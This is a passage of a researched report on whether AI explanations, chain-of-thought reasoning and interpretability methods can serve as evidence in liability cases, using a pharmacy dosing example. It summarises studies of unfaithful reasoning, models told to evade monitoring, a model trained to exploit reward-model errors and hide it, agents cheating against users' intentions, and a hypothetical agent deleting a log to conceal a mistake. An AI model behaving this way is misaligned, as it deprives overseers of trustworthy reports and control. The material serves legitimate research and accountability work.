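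This experiment is now seven years old, but the problem persists, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the same attack. Investigators can also catch the trick in simpler ways. They may find the detector if they can read the code. With records of past decisions, they can compare how the system treated real people of different races, because the disguise works only on artificial cases. The trick is most dangerous when a regulator can query the model but cannot see its code or past decisions.

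### What SHAP values can't reveal

SHAP can mislead even when no one is trying to deceive. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models, including most neural networks, SHAP values may be no better than random guessing at revealing how a model's output would respond to a change in one feature.

Suppose a loan model's only feature is income. SHAP values have to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, so income's SHAP value is that whole difference. When the applicant's score equals the average, income gets a SHAP value of zero, even if a slightly higher income would have got her the loan.

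In the proof, a user looks at the SHAP values and guesses whether the model's output depends on a feature when that feature is close to the applicant's own value. In the worst case, a rule that correctly flags 80% of the models that do depend on it will also wrongly flag at least 80% of those that don't. The result also applies to Integrated Gradients, another popular method, and to any method with two of SHAP's mathematical properties. It doesn't apply to models that only add up their features.

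A worst case might never come up in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They then tried to tell from the explanations whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

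They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times with the feature changed. If a single run has a one-in-ten chance of revealing that the output depends on postcode, 30 independent runs will reveal it about 96% of the time. This is the same idea as replaying a decision from logs with one thing changed, and it doesn't require a theory of how much each feature contributed.

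### When the explainer has something to lose

The company that made a decision often chooses the explanation too. A bank that has refused a loan, for example, has a reason to give an explanation that the applicant can't challenge. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts such cases with ones where everyone wants the same thing, as when a company builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and wants its explanations to help the doctors who use it.

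Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can do this without falsifying anything, because it chooses the method, its settings, the people it compares the applicant with, and the model itself. On a dataset of German loan applicants with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On a medical dataset, SHAP could give quite different explanations of the same prediction for two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions. In another test, SHAP explanations of a model that was 96% accurate were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random answers.

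The bank in the loan example could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with a typical income, without telling her that a different postcode would also have been enough. If her postcode is a stand-in for race, the bank has left out the fact that matters most to her case. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) fear that laws requiring explanations could become a box-ticking exercise for similar reasons.

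Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. That seems right if the question is how much each feature contributed. It is less convincing if the question is whether a bank would still have refused an applicant had a particular entry in their data been different, which a court is more likely to ask. Once the court specifies the alternative entry, running the model gives a definite answer. Bordt and colleagues themselves recommend testing decisions directly over relying on explanations, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears. Their argument is strongest when the company using the model picks the explanation and nobody else can run the model.

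### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for using models that people can read directly instead of explaining black-box models after the fact. She objects that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, the person reading it cannot know whether their own case is in the other 10%.

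Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. She reports that a model with three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and their errors are independent, about 73% of COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. Defendants can check the three-rule model themselves, and an investigator can see at once which rule produced the result.

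Many researchers believe that readable models are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee describe a tension between accuracy and interpretability, and Krishna and colleagues say that complex models often do better. Rudin says it is a myth that there has to be a trade-off, at least for tables of meaningful features such as income or age. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Understanding the results helped her team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) discusses her proposal to ban black-box models from decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless the deployer can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate.

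This argument is strong for loans and bail, but it does not extend to everything AI does. Rudin accepts that neural networks have greatly improved accuracy on images, though she thinks researchers can make parts of them interpretable. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can hold a conversation, so the pharmacy could not have replaced its chat assistant with one. But it could have taken doses from a fixed table and used the language model only for the rest of the conversation. Deployers can often separate out the dangerous step this way, even if the whole system is too complicated to read.

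Readable models also have problems. Krishna and colleagues cite a study in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. Slack and colleagues cite research showing that bias can be hard to detect even in a fully transparent model, because harmless-looking features can be correlated with race. Companies also have a reason to resist them, since it is difficult to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

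### Post-hoc explanations as evidence in court

Legal scholars have been more hopeful about post-hoc explanations than many computer scientists have. Martins, Padovan and Reed argue in *Black is the new orange* that technical explanations can help courts decide AI cases under existing tort law, in both common-law and civil-law countries, until legislators create new rules. In *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation* (2022), Fraser, Snoswell and Simcock combine explanation methods with court procedure. They aim to hold developers and buyers of AI accountable for failing to take appropriate care, according to an announcement from a research centre where two of them work (Dela Cruz, *ACM FAccT 2022*, 2022).

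Explanations are probably most useful for proving that a developer missed a flaw it should have caught. If LIME shows that a medical system relied on a label in the corner of an X-ray, a patient's lawyers can argue that a careful developer would have found this before release. The developer could hardly call the check impractical. In 2016, LIME could already explain a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees in less than three seconds on a laptop, and one by a large image classifier in about ten minutes. The lawyers would still need to confirm the finding by removing the label and running the system again.

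Explanations can also help establish what caused the output, but only if the expert tests the actual model. According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal record. A model that approximates another's predictions can rely on completely different features, and a competent opposing expert would point this out. COMPAS might still treat Black defendants unfairly, but a comparison of outcomes would be better evidence of that than an approximation of the model.

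Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, regards the problem of many hands as the main difficulty for tort law, and better explanations would not solve it. Ken Abraham and Cathy Sharkey also doubt that opacity defeats claims over AI. The abstract of their *Untangling AI Liability*, reproduced on LexBlog, says that existing tort principles can resolve many of the apparent difficulties.

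Claimants still need access to the system. Courts already have procedures for balancing a company's commercial secrets against the other side's need for evidence (Route Fifty, *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?*, 2022). But Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) warn that people may become unable to contest AI decisions without special access, support or knowledge. The applicant in the loan example would probably need a lawyer, an expert and a court order to see the four scores, which the bank could produce in seconds.

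## A model's own written reasoning as evidence

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations account for a decision after the model has made it. Developers train many language models, known as reasoning models, to work through a problem in text before they answer or act. This text is called a chain of thought, and the event log can store it with a timestamp.

Like an engineer's memo from before a crash, a model's written reasoning is mostly in ordinary language and dates from before the harm. In the pharmacy case, it could point to different causes even if the final answer were identical. The model might have written that the leaflet's figure is a maximum for hospital patients and that the customer is probably at home, but that it will give the figure anyway. That would suggest that it had recognized the limit, so a clearer leaflet might not have helped. If the model instead reasoned as if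 the customer were a hospital nurse, the system prompt may have described the pharmacy's customers badly.

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is not a direct view of how the model works. It estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, the share was 38%.

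### Why the text may mislead

A model's chain of thought is itself an output, and the answer that follows may not depend on it. Its value as evidence depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can be unfaithful. The model may have already reached an answer, so the text only justifies it. Writing the text may help the model compute the answer even though the words don't describe that computation. Or the wording may encode information that a human reader can't see, which is called steganography.

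A model's written reasoning can also be wrong about what the model did. According to *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), even many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, occasionally claim to have checked their answers on the web. A log of the model's tool use would show whether it searched.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by giving the model a reason for its answer that they already know about:

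1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases mentions the hint.

When models switch their answers after seeing a hint, the faithfulness rate is the share of those answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this approach to 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, who found that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert swayed models whose written reasoning never mentioned them.

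Reasoning models mention the cues that changed their answers more often than earlier models do, but not reliably. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cue in 0% to 59% of switched answers, depending on the type of cue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, did so in at most 7%. Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and more than 10,000 switched answers.

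| Test | Model | Switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young, 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest) | 89.9% |
| Young, 2026 | GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% |
| Young, 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Young, 2026 | QwQ-32B | 56.3% |
| Young, 2026 | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest) | 39.7% |

The two results for DeepSeek-R1 are very different. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the tests, and that he counted more things as a mention. Even on the same texts, his two methods of counting gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. An expert witness who quotes one of these figures as the reliability of a model's reasoning should expect to be challenged on it in cross-examination.

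Some kinds of hint also appear in the written reasoning more often than others. In Young's test, 79% of the influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key appeared in the reasoning, compared with 54% of those presented as an expert's opinion and 36% of those presented as the model's own supposed earlier answer. This is a problem for inquiries into chatbots that agree too readily with their users, because social pressure seems to be left out of the text most often.

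Agents raise a further problem because much of the information that influences them comes through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, using the same words in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. When a model's answer followed the preference, its reasoning was less likely to mention the decision to tailor the answer if the information had come from a tool. This was true of every model, with gaps ranging from 8 to 77 percentage points. The reasoning was also less complete when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make it more complete. The pharmacy's assistant gets its leaflets through a search tool, so if the same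 pattern holds for facts, its reasoning could easily leave out the leaflet that misled it.

How much such an omission tells an investigator depends on how often the chain of thought mentions things that influenced the answer. Suppose the other evidence makes it 50% likely that an outdated leaflet changed the answer, and the chain of thought doesn't mention the leaflet. If the text would mention an influential leaflet 70% of the time, and would never mention one that had no effect, the probability falls to 23%. If it would mention an influential leaflet only 25% of the time, the probability falls only to 43%, so the omission is weak evidence that the leaflet had no effect.

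Investigators also need the original text of the model's reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a provider's summary can omit doubts and changes of mind, and that the explanation shown to the user may omit even more. In Young's study, a rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Developers have reasons to withhold the raw text, including the risk that competitors could train their own models on it. Davies and Bearman therefore propose giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers.

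### Editing the reasoning

A hint test checks whether the written reasoning leaves something out. To find out whether the answer depends on that reasoning, researchers change the text and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested four changes: cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake, replacing all of it with rows of dots, and rewording it.

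In one of the study's questions, 30% of a population owns a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model continued from there to 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67% instead. Its answer to that question clearly depended on the written steps.

The written reasoning often didn't change the answer. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, the full reasoning changed it less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra problems. The rows of dots brought no improvement, which suggests that the model was not using the extra text just as room to compute. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, so there was no sign of a code hidden in the wording. These results come from a model that wrote about four sentences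 per question, while the median chain of thought in Young's study was between 827 and 3,818 tokens (short pieces of text), depending on the model.

Long reasoning makes editing tests harder to interpret. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step rarely has much effect, because the model can recover the answer from the other steps. If two sentences contain the same figure, and either is enough to produce the wrong dose, removing only one will make it look irrelevant. An investigator should therefore also try changing every sentence that contains the figure at the same time.

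A changed answer can also mislead, because the model may simply be following the altered text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, altered steps in a small model's reasoning on artificial lookup tasks, and the answer changed as predicted in 88% of cases. This fell to 77% when they made the corresponding change inside the model and left the earlier text unchanged. The gap was widest on the easiest tasks. Editing tests may therefore exaggerate how much an answer depended on the reasoning.

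Investigators can use the same approach on a single decision if they change only the reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) does this with models that choose movements from images and instructions, keeping the images, instructions and model the same. In one version, the replacement reasoning is plausible throughout but reaches the opposite conclusion about direction, to check that the model isn't just copying words like "turn right". For the pharmacy, an engineer could replace "hospital maximum" with "home maximum" in the stored reasoning and let the model finish its answer many times with each wording.

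### Tasks that need written steps

Much of the disagreement about chains of thought comes from testing them on different kinds of task. A model can use a hint such as "the professor favours B" without writing anything down, so there is little reason for the hint to appear in the text. But it may need to write out a long calculation or a complicated plan to keep track of it.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals its use of a clue. It gave models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took work to decipher, such as an email explaining that the answer was four more than the solution to a brainteaser. In 21,272 runs where the model could not use the clue without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the text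 plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for working it out.

That standard is deliberately lenient. In one of METR's made-up examples, the model attributes the numbers to a dream in its reasoning but works through the clue's arithmetic correctly. A reader can see how the model got the answer, even though the text is false about where the numbers came from. This may be enough for an engineer looking for a fault, but not for a court that needs to know which document the model relied on. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

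*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide by stopping two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, partway through their reasoning and making them answer. On general-knowledge questions, the models could often give their final answer long before a reader could predict it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's ability to give its final answer grew at about the same pace as a reader's ability to predict it. GPT-OSS showed the same tendency less strongly.

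An investigator can do something similar by having the model answer without any written reasoning. If the pharmacy's assistant gives the wrong dose just as often without it, its chain of thought deserves less weight as evidence. A model probably doesn't need written steps to copy a figure from a leaflet, but an agent that spends hours getting around a security check probably does.

However, fewer tasks now require a model to write out its steps. According to Davies and Bearman, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model could do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra has more control over its reasoning text than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the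 company saw no sign of steganography. Google DeepMind also describes its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remains legible. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning can make the text less informative.

Informative text is useful only if the reader understands it. METR had another language model read the reasoning, and that model detected 99.3% of the runs in which a clue was used. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three language models the harder task of judging whether analyses of security flaws in code were correct. The panel saw the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, but labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. All three models accepted one analysis that was wrong about how basic text functions in the code worked. Investigators who use AI to read thousands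 of pages of reasoning should have people check the passages that matter.

### Whether a model "knew" or "intended"

People who read a model's written reasoning soon start to describe the model as they would a person. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) concludes that AI systems "are aware" that their cheating goes against users' intentions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) says that agents "believed" a scoring program would read their transcripts. Avoiding such words altogether would make many reports hard to read, but in a finding of fact they can make it unclear how much the investigator has shown.

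"The assistant knew the dose was unsafe" could mean that the leaflet in its input contained a warning, that its reasoning repeated the warning, or that the warning affected what it did. Investigators can establish the first from the log and the second from the chain of thought, but they need an experiment to establish the third. Some readers will also take "knew" to mean that the assistant was conscious of the danger, which none of this evidence shows. Li and colleagues recommend that anyone drawing conclusions from a chain of thought label each step of the inference as supported, unsupported or assumed. Investigators who do this could reasonably use "knew" as shorthand, as long as they define it.

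If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a warning, that doesn't prove the model missed it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites research in which measurements inside a model, taken before it had written any reasoning, predicted whether it would use a hint as accurately as a monitor that read the whole text could.

Calling an outcome "intended" is a stronger claim, because it implies that the model acted in order to bring it about. Suppose an agent deletes a log after writing that the log would reveal its mistake. What it wrote is evidence that it meant to hide the mistake. That evidence would be stronger if the agent left the log alone in reruns where the log contained nothing incriminating. If it deleted the log just as often in those reruns, tidying up would be a better explanation than concealment.

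A model's written reasoning also doesn't prove what the company knew. The assistant's reasoning might mention the hospital limit without anyone at the pharmacy or the developer ever reading it. An AI system cannot bear legal responsibility, so a lawyer who needs to prove knowledge has to show what people knew, using test results, complaints and warnings. OpenAI's safety overview, for example, shows that on 3 September 2026 the company knew that Astra's reasoning had become less informative, so OpenAI could hardly claim later that it had no reason to doubt an innocent-looking chain of thought.

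Monitoring can alert a company to a danger that appears in its model's own text. OpenAI runs automated checks for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools in its public products. If a check flags a dangerous plan and an employee reads the alert, the company knows about the danger. If nobody opens the alert, a court may have to decide whether a reasonable company would have read it.

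## Testing causes inside the model

A model's written reasoning may leave out whatever produced its answer, and methods such as LIME and SHAP mostly compare inputs with outputs. Someone with the model's parameters can also experiment on the calculations between input and output. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability.

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. Activations depend on the input, while the model's parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is a single number. In this field, "feature" usually means a pattern of activations that corresponds to something people recognise, such as a city or a medical warning, rather than an input like income or postcode.

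Suppose the engineers in the pharmacy case find a feature that is active whenever a text is about hospital care, and see that it was active when the assistant gave the wrong dose. This is only a correlation. The feature may have led the model to give the hospital dose, or it may have been active only because the leaflet contained the word "hospital", while something else produced the dose. To find out, the engineers have to run the same input through the same model, change only that feature, let the later layers recompute, and see whether the dose changes. This intervention applies the but-for test to a part of the model, with much tighter control than an experiment on the customer would allow.

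### Activation patching

A standard intervention is activation patching, which replaces an activation with the value it would have had for a different input, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the software saves its activations.
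2. In the corrupted run, the model receives "The Colosseum is in", and the software records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the software overwrites the activation of one component with the value saved from the clean run.

If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that separates the two cases. To measure the effect, researchers often take the raw score that the model gives "Paris" and subtract the score it gives "Rome". Suppose the difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run. The patching score is then:

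(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3/4

The component restores 75% of the effect, so its score is 0.75. A score of 0 would mean the patch did nothing, and 1 would mean it fully restored the clean result. Researchers repeat the third run for every component they suspect. A late component may only pass on what earlier ones computed, so the scores are not shares of a total.

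The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that comparing the Colosseum sentence with one about the Louvre locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian version locates the parts that deal with the language. In the pharmacy case, engineers could change the leaflet to study how the model handled it, or change the customer to a nurse to study how the model handled the person asking. Components that work the same way in both runs don't show up. An expert witness who reports a patching result should therefore say which two inputs it compares.

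Engineers can also patch in the opposite direction, copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying from clean to corrupted tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from corrupted to clean tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can disagree for the same reason that the but-for test fails when a bank has two grounds for refusing a loan. If either of two components is enough to produce the wrong dose, breaking one changes nothing, but copying either into a run with the right dose brings the error back. If the error needs both components, breaking either one removes it, but copying in only one has no effect. An investigator who runs only one test could miss a real cause.

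The result also depends on how researchers create the corrupted run. Some add random noise to the name of the landmark instead of swapping in another landmark. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on the language model GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak in the effect around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model retrieves facts, but that peak barely stood out when they swapped the landmark. Across several settings, the highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with swapping. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text never produces. The unit of measurement can also mislead. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to an answer's raw score might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

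### Ablation and steering

Ablation means removing a part of the model to see what changes. Engineers usually set the part's activations to zero or to their average over many texts. If the wrong dose disappears, the part was necessary for it, but perhaps only because the model needs that part to process English at all. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations because the second prompt can keep the same language and subject and change only one detail.

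Ablation can also make an important component look minor. In some models, backup components take over when the main one stops working, much as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. If a component normally adds 2.0 to an answer's score, removing it would then lower the score by only 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda note that an effect of this size is usually still visible. Engineers can also remove the main component and its backup together, once they know the backup exists.

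Steering means turning a feature up or down to see how the output changes. If turning up the hospital-care feature makes the assistant recommend larger doses in many conversations, the feature can cause such errors. That doesn't show that it caused this one, particularly if the engineers turned it up far beyond any level it reaches in normal use. Turning the feature down in the customer's own conversation is a better test of whether it caused the error there.

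### Finding features to test

All these experiments require the investigator to decide which part of the model to change. Single neurons seemed a poor choice for a long time because many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second, smaller neural network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features from a very long list, with only a few active at a time. People then label each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active.

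Attribution graphs show how such features affect each other as the model produces one particular output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs by training a more readable replacement for part of the model. They run it on one prompt and draw an arrow from each active feature to the later features it influences. An arrow's strength is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the second. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software keeps only the most influential features. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

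In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The graph suggested that the model had worked in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and had also taken a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. They then tested the two-step account in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features made it name other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

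That last experiment is much stronger evidence than the graph, which describes the replacement and gives only a hypothesis about the model itself. The methods divide as follows:

| Method | What the investigator does | Does it intervene in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading SAE features | Lists the features that are active for an input | No |
| Attribution graph | Calculates how features in a replacement model contribute to an output | No, but researchers can test the graph by intervening |
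| Activation patching | Copies an activation from one run into another | Yes |
| Ablation | Removes a component or sets it to an average value | Yes |
| Steering | Turns a feature up or down | Yes |

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful examples they published capture only a small part of the model's workings. Someone investigating a harm has to study the prompt that caused it, and can't switch to another as researchers can when a graph is unreadable.

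Much of the computation also remains unexplained. In a test on a small model, the best replacement model predicted the same next piece of text as the original only half the time. Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms to make the two models match on the prompt they are studying, but nobody can interpret those terms. The graphs also don't explain the model's attention, which moves information from one place in the text to another. In the pharmacy case, a graph might show that the figure came from the third line of the leaflet, but not why the model used that line instead of the warning below it.

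### A contest to find a hidden objective

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether such tools help in a real investigation by giving four teams a model with a known fault. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe this test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal this. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly favour. The researchers call this tendency an objective, meaning only that the model behaves consistently with it across many settings.

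The teams didn't know any of this. They had to explain why the model ended its poems with verses about the poem itself, and to list other behaviours with the same root cause. To succeed, a team had to trace the verses to errors in reward models and find more than 90% of the other behaviours.

| Team | Access | What the team did | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters and training data | Found a feature for reward-model errors with an SAE | 1.5 |
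| 2 | Parameters and training data | Combined SAEs with prompts that started the model's answer for it | 31 |
| 3 | Parameters and training data, but no SAEs | Got keywords from similar prompts, then searched the training data | 10 |
| 4 | Could only send the model prompts | Failed, finding less than 15% of the behaviours | More than 70 |

The training data, rather than SAEs, may explain this success, because Team 3 never used its access to the parameters. Marks and colleagues later took the sentence that had led Team 1 to the feature and searched the training data for passages with a similar meaning. One of the invented documents ranked 20th. That search used a separate, small model, so Team 1 could probably have solved the puzzle without looking inside the audited model.

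SAEs had a clearer advantage when the search started from a symptom, as an inquiry into harm usually does. If a model puts chocolate in an omelette recipe, searching the training data for similar text turns up more recipes. The SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. Anthropic's summary, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), reports that switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. The full paper is more cautious, reporting that for some behaviours, turning up the relevant feature had a strong effect in the wrong direction. The researchers don't yet know why, so the experiments are good evidence that the features affect the model's behaviour but weaker evidence about how they do so.

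The exercise was also easier than many real investigations. About one in every 10,000 documents in the main collection of training data stated the secret outright, whereas there may be no document that states the cause of a real fault. There were only four teams, and they differed in size and experience, so the hours in the table are weak evidence of how good each method is.

### Whether single neurons are readable after all

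SAEs and replacement models are both approximations, so a finding may describe the approximation instead of the model. Reading the model's own neurons would largely avoid this problem, and several groups argued in 2026 that people can do so. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, meaning that researchers don't need more of them to trace a behaviour.

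In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and more modern models, but presents the argument as a working hypothesis. The 90% figure comes from preliminary checks and depends on what counts as one job.

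Researchers in an Anthropic programme looked at what a neuron adds to the output, as well as what activates it. One of their neurons adds the word "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, two topics that seem unrelated if one looks only at what activates the neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so an investigator shouldn't expect to trace a wrong dose to a single neuron.

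The number of neurons involved may be the bigger obstacle. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one model. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their loss from rising by more than that. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each piece of text rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, which is more than a person could read even if each neuron is readable.

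Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Such techniques may not work on the models most likely to be involved in a lawsuit. The blogger testingthewaters notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs, but expects that at least some of the techniques do.

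In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. Shone and Dunlap also examined models retrained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If someone later used such a model in an attack, this kind of evidence could undermine a developer's claim that the model no longer contained the knowledge.

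### Several accounts of one behaviour

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotions. They had run so many comparisons, without correcting for the number, that some were bound to look meaningful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem. Several of its methods, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random parameters.

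They also raise the problem of identifiability, which is whether the evidence can single out one explanation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example using the type of replacement that Lindsey and colleagues used. In a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, the replacement could produce the right outputs but turn a chain of several steps into a sum of direct connections, which hid how the model reached those outputs. In real language models, two kinds of replacement sometimes imply sharply different accounts of the same behaviour, which is preliminary evidence that the problem occurs there too.

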